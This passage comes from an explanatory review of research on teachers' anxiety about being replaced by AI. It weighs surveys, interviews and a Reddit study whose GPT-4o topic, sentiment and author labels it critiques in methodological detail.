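Attitudes and acceptance clearly improved, but anxiety about being replaced barely changed. The 95% confidence interval for the change in anxiety runs from a fall of 0.57 to a rise of 0.43, so the course could have modestly lowered or raised it, and a group of 34 was too small to detect an effect of that size.

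The result also casts some doubt on interpreting correlations as causal. Before the course, trainees with better attitudes towards AI were less anxious about it (a correlation of −0.55). If better attitudes reduced anxiety to that extent, the improvement in attitudes during the course should have lowered total anxiety by about 0.4 points. Total anxiety rose by 0.06 points, and the largest fall consistent with the data was 0.33 points.

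Sat had no comparison group, so it can't show what would have happened without the course. AI was improving quickly at the time, and if trainees elsewhere became more anxious, a course that kept anxiety from rising would have been a success. Sat explains that the university offered only one class a term, that it would have been unfair to deny AI tools to some final-semester students, and that students in separate groups would have shared what they learned. The study treats its results as evidence of change but doesn't claim that the course caused it.

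The course concentrated on practical skills and left little time to discuss how trainees felt about AI or what it might do to society, which Sat suggests is why their anxiety didn't fall. The study cites other evidence that combining skills with reflection and ethical discussion can reduce anxiety modestly. Another possible explanation is that the trainees had just spent a term watching AI help with every stage of a research project, which gave them no particular reason to think their future jobs would be unaffected.

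### Whether anxiety is the cause

All these studies of teachers except Sat surveyed people only once, so they can show that anxious teachers are less engaged, but not whether the anxiety or the disengagement came first. A teacher who has lost interest in the job may stop adapting it, fall behind with new tools, and then start to worry about AI.

The figures from Guangdong fit this reversed order at least as well. Calculated from only the three published correlations between anxiety, job crafting and engagement, ignoring background factors such as gender, the indirect effect is about −0.08 in Cui and colleagues' order and about −0.11 when the model starts with engagement and ends with anxiety. Both models rearrange the same three correlations, so a significant indirect effect is no evidence for the order Cui and colleagues chose, and the larger figure doesn't prove that the reversed order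 is right.

Measuring anxiety and engagement on the same form creates another problem. A teacher who is exhausted or has had a terrible day may answer everything negatively, which would produce a correlation between anxiety and low engagement even if neither affected the other. To check for this, Cui and colleagues tested whether a single factor dominated the answers. The largest factor accounted for 32% of the variation, below the usual limit of 40%. That rules out an extreme problem, but teachers' moods could still account for part of a correlation as modest as −0.32.

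The samples are also weak. Cui and colleagues recruited kindergarten teachers who were easy to reach in three cities, and acknowledge that these teachers may not represent the profession. Wu and Hua asked their own contacts to pass the survey on, and 44% of their respondents came from one province. Wan and colleagues describe their sample as stratified and random, but they found teachers through online forums, social media and partner schools. Wu and Wee selected teachers at random, but from a single university. None of the averages therefore reliably represents Chinese teachers in general, or teachers elsewhere.

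*The Impact of AI-Induced Job Replacement Anxiety on Work Motivation, Turnover Intention* (Yamada, Kursim and colleagues, 2026) is the strongest attempt to establish cause and effect, though it is not specific to teaching. It analysed answers from 9,117 Japanese workers who had used AI. Its item, "I am anxious that my job might be replaced by AI", is also better than most items in the teacher studies because it is about the respondent's own job.

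People who worry a lot in general may also enjoy their work less, which could explain a link between anxiety about being replaced and low engagement. To address this, Yamada and colleagues used the International Labour Organization's exposure scores for occupations as an instrument, meaning something that should affect engagement only by making workers more or less anxious. A worker's temperament can't change her occupation's score, so temperament is a less likely explanation if people in exposed occupations are more anxious and less engaged.

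Yamada and colleagues concluded that replacement anxiety made workers less engaged and more inclined to quit, and made their work feel less meaningful. They reasoned that people who expect to lose their job have less to gain from working hard or staying. Middle-aged workers were an exception, as anxiety seemed to make them hold on to their jobs.

The method assumes that exposure to AI affects engagement only through anxiety about being replaced, which is doubtful. Clerical jobs are among the most exposed, and clerks may be less engaged because the work is dull. The finding is still worrying for schools. If young teachers react as young Japanese workers appear to, some may leave because they fear losing jobs that AI is unlikely to take, and schools that already struggle to fill posts would have more vacancies.

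Cui and colleagues call for studies that follow the same teachers over time, as do Wu and Wee, who suggest at least two semesters. Researchers could then compare teachers who started the year equally engaged and see whether those who were more anxious in autumn were less engaged by spring. The same data could test whether low engagement comes before anxiety. But a budget crisis could raise anxiety in autumn and damage morale by spring without the anxiety causing the damage to morale, or the reverse.

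An experiment would deal with that problem. Wu and Wee propose comparing AI training designed for particular subjects with general training, which would at least supply the comparison group that Sat lacked. For a more direct test, a school district could guarantee that AI will not lead to job cuts, starting with a randomly chosen half of its schools. If replacement anxiety reduces engagement, teachers in those schools should become less anxious first and more engaged afterwards.

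## What teachers say in interviews about losing parts of their work

When researchers interview teachers about AI, few of the teachers they quote talk about being dismissed. Most talk about which tasks they would happily hand over and which they couldn't give up and still feel like teachers. Unlike a questionnaire that scores replacement anxiety, an interview can show how a teacher came to her fear, though not how many others share it.

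### Relief and displacement in an American district

For *Relief or displacement?*, Dangol, Bowers and colleagues (2025) interviewed 22 schoolteachers from one large American district in spring 2025, for about an hour each over Zoom. The district has about 38,000 pupils, who together speak more than 160 languages, and has long been short of teachers. It had adopted MagicSchool AI, a platform that produces lesson plans and other materials for teachers, and encouraged staff to try it, but had no formal policy yet on using AI in class.

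Two of the researchers labelled passages in the transcripts with codes such as "Time Saving" and "Loss of Human Connections". They first labelled two transcripts separately, then compared their labels and agreed on a list of codes. They tested and revised the list over four rounds, using two new transcripts each time. The final list had 10 main codes and 45 subcodes, which the team applied to every interview and grouped into themes. Having two coders makes the themes less dependent on one reader's impressions. But the first author picked the quotations that best illustrated each theme, so the number of quotations on a subject is a poor measure of how often it came up.

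The teachers interviewed wanted relief from routine work but feared losing the intellectual and relational parts of the job. A middle school social studies teacher who used AI only about once a month said that teachers work about 80 hours a week, and that so much grading and planning kept them from being at their best in class. She wanted AI to act as an assistant for "the more bureaucratic stuff". She also thought only about 2% of children could teach themselves from a book or an online course, because the rest need a relationship with a teacher. On that view, she could hand over a lot of paperwork without becoming any less necessary.

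Teachers disagreed about which parts of their work were routine. One was glad to spend less time brainstorming lessons alone, and another valued AI as a "thought partner" when she was exhausted. But a high school teacher with more than a decade's experience saw coming up with ideas as the part that mattered, and she asked, "If AI's doing all this work, then what am I doing?"

This teacher's question came from something closer to guilt than to fear of redundancy, and she didn't reach it by adding up the hours AI could save. She used MagicSchool about once a week and opposed banning AI for pupils, but using AI felt to her like "kind of cheating", because people in education ought to be able to think and come up with ideas themselves. If AI supplies the ideas, a teacher may keep her job but no longer know what she contributes to it.

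Psychologists would call this a threat to professional identity. *Perceived AI teaching integration and AI-related teaching innovative behavior* explains that people can feel such a threat even when they have no prospect of being replaced, for example when their expertise seems to count for less. Programming instructors interviewed for *ClassAid* (2026) came closer to fearing for their jobs. One asked, "what do they still need us for?" on hearing about an AI assistant that would give students feedback in class. Another said that students stopped coming for help once they had asked the AI. An employer could more easily do without an instructor whom students no longer consult.

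In the American district, other people reinforced teachers' feeling that using AI was cheating. A pupil who saw a substitute teacher using ChatGPT told him, "You're cheating". An elementary teacher expected some parents to be very upset if they found out she used AI, and to think she wasn't supporting their children properly. This stigma probably slows the loss of tasks to AI, as does the belief among many college teachers that grading essays with AI is cheating. But the stigma may not last long once an employer approves of AI. A science teacher who had been hesitant kept using AI after the district encouraged it, because she knew she wouldn't get into trouble.

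Teachers also set their own limits on using AI, and these varied. A middle school teacher said that taking a lesson plan from AI and using it unread was "not okay". Another edited whatever AI wrote until it sounded like her. The teacher who felt she was cheating had noticed when her principal's messages changed style, and knew AI was writing them. One teacher let AI help him grade after removing pupils' names, while a high school social studies teacher used it as a starting point for feedback and thought teachers should grade writing themselves.

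The same social studies teacher planned to have an AI avatar deliver lessons during absences, so that the substitute could "just push the play button". Dangol and colleagues present this as creative experimentation, and it may well be better for the class than a worksheet. But the substitute would no longer teach the lesson, which is a fairly clear case of deskilling. Teachers may notice displacement sooner when it affects their own work.

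None of the teachers quoted in the study talks about losing the job itself, but this is weak evidence that none of them feared it. The interviews covered how the teachers first came across AI, how they used it, and what had changed in their schools. The district's director of educational technology emailed the invitations while the district was promoting AI. Teachers who disliked AI may have ignored the email. Those who replied had more reason to be tactful than teachers who post under pseudonyms on Reddit, and they may have softened what they said, even though the researchers promised not to name them in print.

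The sample looks keen on AI. Of the 17 teachers whose frequency of use is listed, 14 used it at least once a week. In an Ipsos survey a year later, 54% of schoolteachers said they used it weekly for planning or administration. The sample also included some critics. One science teacher, who used AI about once a week, claimed to be perhaps "the most vocally against it" at their school, on environmental grounds.

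Even a random sample of 22 teachers would probably miss some of the less common fears. If one teacher in twenty had a particular fear, the chance that none of the 22 had it would be 0.95 to the power of 22, or about one in three.

### Language teachers and "substitution anxiety"

Interviews with language teachers contain much more direct talk of replacement. For *From technology anxiety to technology symbiosis*, Zhao and Xie (2026) interviewed ten foreign language teachers, aged 42 to 59, at Chinese universities between May and July 2025. They chose the ten from 114 questionnaire respondents, aiming for a mix of ages, ranks, types of university and levels of anxiety. Using grounded theory, in which researchers build a theory from the interviews instead of testing an existing one, they found four kinds of anxiety.

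| Anxiety | What the teacher fears | What one teacher said |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | AI can do the work at the core of her expertise | AI translations were faster and more accurate than human ones |
| Autonomy | The university dictates how she uses AI | Some management systems force teachers to use AI functions |
| Generational | Younger colleagues and students are better at it | Older teachers learn more slowly and forget without practice |
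| Ethical | Students use AI to avoid learning | Students have AI write a role-play, then copy it out |

Substitution anxiety is the closest of these to a fear of job loss, but Zhao and Xie use the term more broadly, for the unease of watching a machine do what a teacher has spent decades learning to do. The 50-year-old associate professor who compared the translations asked, "if machines can do this, what is left for us?" A 44-year-old lecturer, on first trying ChatGPT, wondered whether anyone still needed English or translation majors. Zhao and Xie think this anxiety is less about job security than about the value of a career spent teaching languages, though it could easily be about both.

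Language teachers face the threat so directly because AI does what their students are there to learn. Unlike history teachers, who use language to teach something else, they train students to translate, write correct sentences and hold a conversation, and a chatbot can do all of that for anyone with a phone. It can also correct errors, which takes up much of a language teacher's day, and complete the exercises she sets. It therefore threatens her tasks, her students' practice and some students' reason for enrolling. In China, companies also sell AI made for English classes, such as essay scorers and speaking tests, so teachers there have seen it used in their own subject.

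Generational anxiety also appears in Wu and Hua's interviews with Chinese teachers of English. One admired a colleague's demonstration of digital teaching but felt pressured because the technology looked too hard to master. Only two of the 16 teachers reported this kind of pressure.

Zhao and Xie think that teachers move past their anxiety in three stages. First, they learn the basics and start checking AI's output against what they know. Then they redesign their teaching around AI. One interviewee's colleague, for example, has students compare essays written before ChatGPT with AI-generated ones, looking for differences in emotion and personal voice. In the last stage, "autonomous symbiosis", teachers decide for themselves what to delegate and see AI as a partner. Long experience can help teachers spot AI's mistakes, but it can also make them rely on habit.

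Some teachers stop making progress or feel they have lost it. A 48-year-old associate professor had tried many times to learn new tools but always returned to her old methods, and said she had "made peace with being a beginner". The associate professor who had asked what was left for teachers later worked out how to deal with students' misuse of AI, but felt she had to start over when her university introduced a new platform.

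The stages are less convincing than the anxieties because Zhao and Xie interviewed each teacher only once and relied on the teachers' memories for the rest. They didn't observe anyone moving from one stage to the next, and they say the model should not be read as a verified timeline. They also call the kind of teacher who emerges at the end a "normative endpoint", meaning what teachers ought to become.

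Teachers can get over substitution anxiety without becoming any harder to replace. The lecturer who wondered about English majors now sets more complex tasks that require wide reading. This may improve the classes, but it won't determine how many school-leavers choose English. Zhao and Xie accept that training in AI skills won't resolve this anxiety, and recommend reflection on what teaching is for. Such reflection might restore a teacher's sense of purpose, but it wouldn't solve a faculty's enrolment problem.

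### What teachers in Pakistan hand over and keep

Asking about one task at a time shows task loss more clearly than asking about AI in general. Farooq, Khan and Raza (2026), in *Standard-Anchored Delegation in Teachers' Use of Generative AI*, interviewed 13 teachers this way in Punjab, Pakistan, between March and October 2026. The teachers worked in government, private, vocational and charity-run institutions, with classes of about 6 to 70 pupils.

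| Task | Would accept an AI draft or more | Ideas or checking only | No AI | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning lessons | 9 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Marking quizzes | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Feedback to students | 6 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Setting learning objectives | 0 | 10 | 1 | 2 |
| Encouragement and emotional support | 2 | 0 | 11 | 0 |

Farooq and colleagues argue that teachers hand work over to AI when they can check the results against an outside source such as a textbook or an answer key. A computer science teacher had AI write a twelve-question test and found that only three or four of the questions matched the textbook. He kept using AI because he could check the textbook to see which questions to discard. Teachers can't check encouragement this way. A biology teacher who used AI to analyse marks still refused to use a forecast based on them to decide the grade of a student who had been in hospital.

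The zero for learning objectives may partly reflect how the question was worded, and not only a firm refusal to let AI do the intellectual core of teaching. The researchers asked about using AI to format objectives, so teachers had no particular reason to say whether they would let it write them.

Four of the five private school teachers would let AI at least draft their quiz marking, compared with one of the six government school teachers. The government school teachers who refused had answer keys and could have checked the results easily, but they objected that students expect to see the teacher's effort. A mathematics teacher thought students would see AI-assisted marking as a shortcut, and another teacher expected them to conclude that anyone who admitted using AI didn't work hard.

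This stigma is much the same as the one in the American district, and it may lead teachers to keep a tedious task because it is visible proof of their work. The stigma could also disappear if students stopped caring. The one student interviewed had no objection to AI's wording as long as the teacher had read the work and made the judgement. The split between schools is based on only 11 people, and a single researcher coded every interview, so a larger study would need to test it.

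### Repairing AI's work

Handing a task to AI can also create new work for teachers. *When the prompting stops*, by Selwyn, Ljungqvist and Sonesson, draws on interviews with 57 teachers at eight schools in Sweden and Australia. The teachers put a great deal of work into reviewing, repairing and sometimes completely redoing what AI produced. One complained that it produced general lesson plans that needed a lot of changes, because it lacked information about the students and the school's rules. Another said its writing "basically sounded like spam", according to EducationHQ's *Teachers spend 'ironic' amount of time re-working AI material*.

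These accounts are fairly reassuring about job loss, because a school that uses AI would still need people who can tell a good lesson from a bad one. They are less encouraging about whether AI will lighten teachers' workload, and it is unclear where the next generation of teachers will learn to judge lessons. In *The Hidden Cost of AI in Schools* (2025), Mishra points out that the 57 teachers all had experience with AI and felt confident using it. New teachers may not notice when AI's work needs fixing.

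A science teacher in Punjab with 17 years' experience used AI to help teach a new topic, and the lesson failed twice. It worked only after the teacher went back to the textbook. The teacher now reads the textbook first and turns to AI once the topic makes sense. A trainee might not have known what had gone wrong. Relying on AI in this way could plausibly lead to deskilling, but none of these studies tested teachers' skills before and after they started using AI, so the interviews can't show that it has happened.

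Researchers also disagree about whether AI could take over the parts that teachers now repair. *Fixing teachers' problems?* (Ljungqvist, Sonesson and Selwyn, 2026) argues from interviews with Swedish teachers that some of teaching depends on tacit knowledge, which nobody can write down or turn into training data. The science teacher in Punjab provides some evidence against this. The teacher gave AI the personal information that a message of encouragement should convey, then accepted its wording. AI still needed someone who knew the student, but the teacher could put at least some of that knowledge into a prompt. When teachers complain that AI doesn't know their students, part of the reason may be that nobody has told it much about them.

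## How job fears appear in a large study of Reddit discussions

Teachers losing their jobs to AI was a minor subject in Reddit discussions of AI and education in 2024. Researchers at Florida Atlantic University collected 1,199 posts and 13,959 comments for *Unpacking Generative AI in Education* (DeVito, Vallala and colleagues, 2025). Only 37 of the posts, or 3.1%, fell under the topic that includes AI replacing teachers. DeVito and colleagues nevertheless write in their abstract that "teachers generally express concern about job security". Their data show this concern only among some teachers.

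Reddit is a website where people write under pseudonyms in forums called subreddits, such as r/Teachers, each on one subject. Anyone can reply to a post, and readers vote posts and comments up or down. Reddit appeals to researchers studying teachers' fears because teachers choose what to discuss there.

### How the researchers collected the posts

DeVito and colleagues searched Reddit for 15 phrases about AI and education and found an average of about 80 posts per phrase. None of the phrases was about jobs, so the study probably missed some posts by teachers worried about losing theirs. But leaving jobs out of the search gives a fairer idea of how often they come up when people discuss AI in education. A search for "AI replacing teachers" would have found little except posts about replacement, making the fear look universal.

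The researchers also collected top-level comments, which reply directly to a post, but not the replies to those comments. If one teacher commented that AI would soon replace all teachers and twenty others argued with her, the study would include her comment but none of their replies.

Two of the five subreddits that supplied most of the material are general AI forums. Many of their users have never taught and may be much keener on AI than most teachers. By contrast, Gaba and De Cristofaro (2026) took 73% of the posts in *Group-Differentiated Discourse on Generative AI in High School Education* from r/Teachers.

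Florida Atlantic University's *Perceptions & Uses of Generative AI in Education from Social Media Data*, a page about a student project that DeVito sponsored in summer 2024, describes the study as part of a larger test of language models against traditional methods. The researchers wanted to know whether GPT-4o, then OpenAI's leading model, could sort and label online discussions better than older software. Fear of job loss was not the main reason for the study. GPT-4o outperformed the older software by a wide margin, but it may still be too crude to measure that particular fear.

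### Sorting posts into topics

An invented post helps to show what the software did:

> Our new AI tutor is great at explaining fractions. I've taught maths here for nine years, and I expect to be gone by summer.

A topic model sorts many texts into themes by the words or meanings they share. The traditional model that DeVito and colleagues tried, latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), ignores word order and groups words that tend to occur in the same posts. If "tutor", "explaining" and "fractions" often appear together, LDA will group them into a topic, and it might then classify a post as 80% about that topic and 20% about another. LDA doesn't name the topics, so a researcher has to read the most typical words in each and decide what they have in common.

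LDA worked badly on these posts. When the researchers set it to find four topics, the words "ai", "student" and "use" were among the top 20 in all four. Nearly every post was about students or teachers using AI, so the most common words did little to distinguish subjects.

GPT-4o instead followed written instructions and produced 12 topics, each with a name and a short description. Every post went into exactly one. The invented post could fit equally well under "Teacher Impact", which covers AI replacing or assisting teachers, classroom management, and relations between teachers and students, or under "Personalized Learning", which covers AI tutors. If it went under Personalized Learning, the teacher's fear of losing her job would not add to the count for Teacher Impact. Similarly, a few of the real negative posts under Personalized Learning argued that AI tutoring could undermine the teacher's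 role.

The comment categories are a bigger problem because the study gave each comment the topic of the post above it. Suppose GPT-4o filed the invented post under Personalized Learning and someone replied, "My school let two people go after buying one of these." The study would count that reply as a comment on personalized learning. It would also count a complaint about cheating under Teacher Impact if the complaint appeared in a thread about AI replacing teachers. The 843 comments in Teacher Impact therefore come from threads about AI's effect on teachers, but it is unknown how many of them discuss that effect.

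DeVito and colleagues compared the two methods using software that turns each text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They then measured how similar the texts within a topic were and how far apart the topics were. GPT-4o produced tidier topics than the best version of LDA, scoring higher on both similarity (0.44 against 0.40) and distance (0.21 against 0.13). In this comparison, they didn't check each post's topic against a human reader's choice, so the scores don't show how many posts were put in the right topic.

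Topics made by language models also tend to be too broad. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help*, Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues (2025) had 120 people use different topic models to answer questions about large document collections. The topics from language models were easier to read than LDA's, but on specialised material they were often so general that users learned little from them. On summaries of US Congress bills, which already had official categories, LDA's groups matched those categories slightly better than the groups from TopicGPT, a method based on a language model.

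The Teacher Impact topic is too broad because it groups teachers who fear that AI will take their jobs with teachers who hope it will take over their paperwork. Anyone studying job loss would want to separate the two groups before counting them.

### Labelling sentiment

Sentiment analysis is the automatic labelling of a text as positive, negative or neutral. Older tools do it with word lists. One of them, VADER, has a list of about 7,500 words, slang terms and emoticons that ten people rated from −4 (extremely negative) to +4 (extremely positive). According to PyPI's *VADER-Sentiment-Analysis*, "good" scores 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. VADER adds up the ratings in a text, adjusts them for things like negation and capital letters, and converts the total *s* into a score between −1 and 1:

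$$\text{score} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{s^2 + 15}}$$

A score of 0.05 or more usually counts as positive, and −0.05 or less as negative. If "great" is the only rated word in the invented post, *s* is 3.1 and the score is 3.1 divided by 4.96, or 0.62. VADER would rate the post clearly positive, although its author expects to be out of work in a few months. VADER has a rule for "not great" but cannot interpret "gone by summer".

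GPT-4o can usually label the posts and comments correctly. To test it, two of the researchers labelled all 1,199 posts and 2,443 of the comments by hand and resolved any disagreements through discussion. They then compared GPT-4o's labels with their own.

| Method | Accuracy on sentiment of comments | Accuracy on authors of posts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with examples in the prompt | 90.6% | 87.3% |
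| GPT-4o, without examples | 84.6% | 80.1% |
| GPT-3.5, with examples in the prompt | 75.5% | 77.6% |
| VADER | 60.2% | Not tested |
| TextBlob (another older tool) | 42.2% | Not tested |

The researchers gave GPT-4o the original post along with each comment but gave VADER only the comment, so the comparison slightly favored GPT-4o. A reply of "Same here" under the invented post means that a second teacher expects to be gone by summer, but on its own it has no sentiment. Leaving out the post was sensible, since VADER would have mixed up its words with those of the comment, but some of the gap comes from the extra information GPT-4o had.

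The GPT models had the most trouble classifying neutral comments. When a student wrote that a teacher had wrongly accused them of using ChatGPT, other users often replied with practical advice, such as writing in Google Drive because it keeps a record of revisions. The models frequently labelled such advice as positive, presumably because it sounded helpful, while the researchers had labelled it neutral. Giving GPT-4o examples reduced these mistakes but did not eliminate them. If a reply to the invented post recommended calling the union, the models could well label it positive too.

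Even a correct sentiment label is weak evidence of whether a writer fears losing their job. *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025) distinguishes sentiment (the tone of a text) from stance (the writer's position on a particular thing). Its example is "The policy is harsh but necessary", which has a negative tone but supports the policy. Similarly, a teacher who wrote "I hate grading and can't wait for AI to do it" would sound negative but want AI to take over the task.

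DeVito and colleagues partly avoided this problem, because their own labels for comments depended on the writer's opinion of AI and not just on tone. But someone in a thread about teachers could still have a negative opinion of AI without fearing for their job, for example because they think the software is bad or are tired of reading essays written by a chatbot.

### Labelling the authors

GPT-4o also labelled the writer of each post and comment as a student, teacher, parent or other. The invented post is easy to label because its writer mentions nine years of teaching maths. If it had said only "Schools won't need so many maths teachers by summer", the writer could have been anyone, and GPT-4o had instructions to choose "other" when in doubt.

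The GPT models tended not to be cautious enough when labelling authors. DeVito and colleagues give a paraphrased example in which someone suggests that grading work done in class would make cheating harder. The researchers labelled this person "other", since a parent or student could have written the comment, but a GPT model might choose "teacher" because the comment sounds like one a teacher would make. In a dataset drawn partly from general AI forums, that mistake would count some non-teachers' opinions about teaching as teachers' opinions.

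For teachers, GPT-4o's result on posts was an F1 score of 0.857. This figure combines precision, the share of authors labelled as teachers whom the researchers also considered teachers, with recall, the share of the teachers that the model found:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

If precision and recall were equal, about one "teacher" label in seven would be wrong. The model applied this label too often, so its precision may have been lower than its recall. With precision of 80% and recall of 92%, which would give the same score, one "teacher" label in five would be wrong.

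These figures are for posts only. The researchers didn't label any comment's author by hand, and comments make up 96% of Teacher Impact (843 of 880 entries). Comments are often short and contain fewer clues, so GPT-4o was probably less accurate on them. Even if it was equally accurate, and its mistakes about authors were unrelated to its mistakes about sentiment, both labels would be right for only about 79% of comments (0.906 × 0.873).

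The researchers acknowledge that their labels are also guesses. They did not try to identify anyone, and nobody can check whether a person who claims to have taught maths for nine years has done so. The label also covers everyone from kindergarten teachers to professors, whose jobs differ greatly in their exposure to AI.

### What the study found about jobs

The table gives the results for the topics closest to teachers' jobs, with three others for comparison. An entry is a post or a comment. The negative share is the number of negative entries divided by the total number of negative and positive entries, excluding neutral ones.

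| Topic | Posts | Comments | Comments per post | Teachers' negative entries | Teachers' positive entries | Negative share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher Impact | 37 | 843 | 22.8 | 192 | 129 | 60% |
| Future of Education | 71 | 877 | 12.4 | 58 | 45 | 56% |
| Student Experience | 58 | 406 | 7.0 | 111 | 84 | 57% |
| Personalized Learning | 216 | 1,059 | 4.9 | 187 | 291 | 39% |
| Ethics & Integrity | 367 | 7,119 | 19.4 | Not given | Not given | Not given |
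| All 12 topics | 1,199 | 13,959 | 11.6 | Not given | Not given | Not given |

Teacher Impact accounts for 3.1% of the posts and 6.0% of the comments. Ethics & Integrity, which is mostly about cheating, has ten times as many posts and just over half of all the comments. So in 2024, people discussing AI in education on Reddit mainly argued about students who used it to cheat, or whose teachers wrongly thought they had.

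Teacher Impact also has the most comments per post of any topic, almost twice the overall average of 11.6. This may reflect one argument about fairness rather than wide interest in the topic. A post about whether teachers can justify using AI to grade while forbidding students to use it received more than 8,000 upvotes, and commenters were split. DeVito and colleagues don't say how many comments it attracted. If the other 36 posts had the average 11.6 comments each, or about 420 in total, this post would need about 420 more to account for the topic's high average. That is quite possible for a post with so many votes.

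The 192 negative entries by teachers are harder to interpret. DeVito and colleagues report that the negative entries in Teacher Impact express concern about changes in education or about AI eventually replacing teachers, but they don't say how many express each concern. The neutral posts in the topic came from teachers who wondered how AI could make them more productive.

Students were more negative than teachers in this topic. They wrote 50 negative entries and 21 positive ones, so 70% of these were negative. Students have no teaching jobs to lose, so something else must have bothered most of them. Perhaps they resented teachers who graded with AI but banned students from using it. Some of the teachers' negative entries presumably had nothing to do with job loss either.

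Under Future of Education, DeVito and colleagues describe job losses facing students about to graduate, rather than teachers. Other negative entries were about the decline of critical thinking, or about degrees such as illustration losing their value. A college teacher of illustration might also worry about that, because fewer students would enrol. The study doesn't count such teachers separately.

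### Whether teachers "generally" worry about job security

None of these results measures how many teachers worried about job security. The closest figure is the 192 negative entries in Teacher Impact. If every one of them expressed a fear of job loss, they would make up 18% of the 1,097 positive or negative entries that teachers wrote in the four topics for which the table gives their numbers. The share would be lower if the total included teachers' entries on cheating, of which there must have been many. It would be higher if teachers had often mentioned their jobs under other topics. Nothing here suggests that it would be close to a majority.

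Teachers were not unusually negative in Teacher Impact either. Across the whole dataset, 46.9% of entries were negative, 37.7% positive and 15.4% neutral, so 55% of the non-neutral entries were negative. The share for teachers in Teacher Impact was only slightly higher, at 60%. With 321 entries, chance alone could move that figure by about 5 points in either direction. The real uncertainty is greater, because people who comment in the same thread influence each other, and one popular thread may have supplied a large part of the total.

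Labelling errors make small gaps like this one even less reliable. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) had 18 language models repeat 37 labelling tasks from published social science studies, then used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses. Even with the best models, about 31% of the conclusions were wrong. More accurate labels reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but did not remove it, because errors that are more common in one group than another can create a false difference or hide a real one. The risk was highest for results near the threshold of statistical significance and fell as the true difference grew.

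One comparison holds up well by that standard. Teachers were much more negative in Teacher Impact (60%) than in Personalized Learning (39%), a 21-point gap that ordinary labelling errors can't easily explain. Teachers on Reddit seem to have been more positive about AI as a way for students to learn than about its possible effects on teaching as a job. The American teachers interviewed about MagicSchool had similarly mixed feelings.

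The study also supports a more modest version of the sentence in the abstract, that teachers expressed concern about job security among other things. Some teachers did write about AI eventually replacing them, although no search phrase mentioned jobs and no researcher had asked. This is useful to know because a fear that people report only when a pollster suggests it may not matter much to them. The abstract's sentence also lists academic integrity and pressure from institutions to adopt AI, and "generally" is much easier to defend for academic integrity.

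The 3.1% is a share of posts, not people, so it isn't comparable to the 20% of American schoolteachers who told Ipsos that AI will eventually reduce the need for them. A teacher who expects AI to take her job in 2035 may still post about the essay she has to mark tonight, because that is the problem she needs help with. How often people post about something depends on how urgent it is, how much there is to say about it, and whether others can help.

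A better measure would not take much work. The Teacher Impact topic has only 880 entries, and two people could read them all in a few days, noting which are about losing a job, losing part of the work, or neither. They could also read a random sample from the other topics to estimate how many job fears the topic model put elsewhere. Baumann and colleagues found that 100 human labels protected against false findings better than 100,000 labels from language models, so even a small sample would help. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes than GPT-4o, but researchers would still have to ask it whether the writer fears losing a teaching job rather than whether the writer sounds unhappy.

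### Who posts on Reddit

Pew Research Center found that 25% of American adults used Reddit in the first half of 2026, including 40% of those under 30 but 18% of those aged 50 to 64. Its report *Americans’ Social Media Use 2025* (2025) found that men were more likely to use Reddit than women, and Democrats more likely than Republicans. About four in ten college graduates used it, compared with 15% of people with no education beyond high school.

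Nearly all American schoolteachers have degrees, so they may well be more likely than the average adult to use Reddit. But about three-quarters are women and many are over 50, and both groups are probably under-represented in the forums. It isn't obvious which way this would bias the results on jobs. Younger teachers have more reason to worry about the long term because they have more working years left, but they may also be more comfortable with AI. In Sichuan, though, age had no clear relationship with anxiety about being replaced.

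DeVito and colleagues counted posts and comments, not people, so a teacher who brought up her job in ten threads would have counted ten times, and one who read the forum but never wrote would not have counted. Staudt Willet and Carpenter (2020), in *For the Longest Time*, collected 696,660 contributions to r/Teachers from 55,148 people over three and a half years, or about 13 each. Presumably a small number of people wrote hundreds and a large number wrote once or twice.

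Teachers who are happy using AI also have less reason to post than those who are upset. In *Does Anyone Else Cry After Work?* (Will, 2022), an Education Week article about r/Teachers, a teacher in Texas warned readers to take the posts "with a grain of salt" because teachers go there for therapy. The forum then had nearly 390,000 subscribers, and Will notes that they do not represent the teaching workforce as a whole. They don't represent teachers worldwide either. For example, Reddit is blocked in China, where most of the recent questionnaires on teachers' AI anxiety come from.

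Will published the article two weeks before ChatGPT came out. Posts about quitting were already constantly near the top of the forum, and a moderator said the tone had become angrier as teachers grew more frustrated with low pay and rising workloads. Strong negative feeling in a later study of AI posts may therefore partly reflect the forum's usual mood. This is another reason to compare topics within a study, as with Teacher Impact and Personalized Learning, rather than rely on a single percentage.

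### What anonymity, voting and moderation do

Teachers write more frankly when they are anonymous. The moderator whom Will interviewed described r/Teachers as a place for teachers to get things off their chest, and the teacher in Texas did not want his real name linked to his account. A teacher who thinks her principal is planning to replace her with software can say so on Reddit without the principal finding out. University of Georgia's *How social media powers discussions of burnout career transition among teachers* (2025) quotes the researcher Wurzburg, who values such posts because they have not passed through the usual research process and their voices are "really authentic".

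Because the posts are anonymous, readers learn very little about who wrote them. To judge whether a fear of job loss is realistic, it would help to know whether the writer has tenure or a contract that ends in May, which subject she teaches, and whether her school is losing pupils. Writers sometimes include these details, but they choose which ones to give. A researcher who finds an alarming post usually can't ask a follow-up question, as an interviewer could.

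Reddit tends to show highly rated posts to more readers, who then add more votes and comments, so a small early lead in votes can grow. A post that says "AI just took my job" has an advantage over one that says "AI has not affected my job". Yüce (2026), in *ChatGPT vs Teachers vs Students*, found that negative themes in education forums drew far more engagement. In a study that counts comments, a subject that provokes people will look more important than one that many people think about without commenting.

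Forums may also make their members gloomier. Amy Stornaiuolo, an education professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told Will that the posts were a useful sign of how teachers were doing, but that a mostly negative forum could reinforce feelings of hopelessness. A teacher who had never worried about AI might start to after reading posts by twenty colleagues who do. If she then posted about her own fear, her post would be sincere but not independent evidence that the fear is common.

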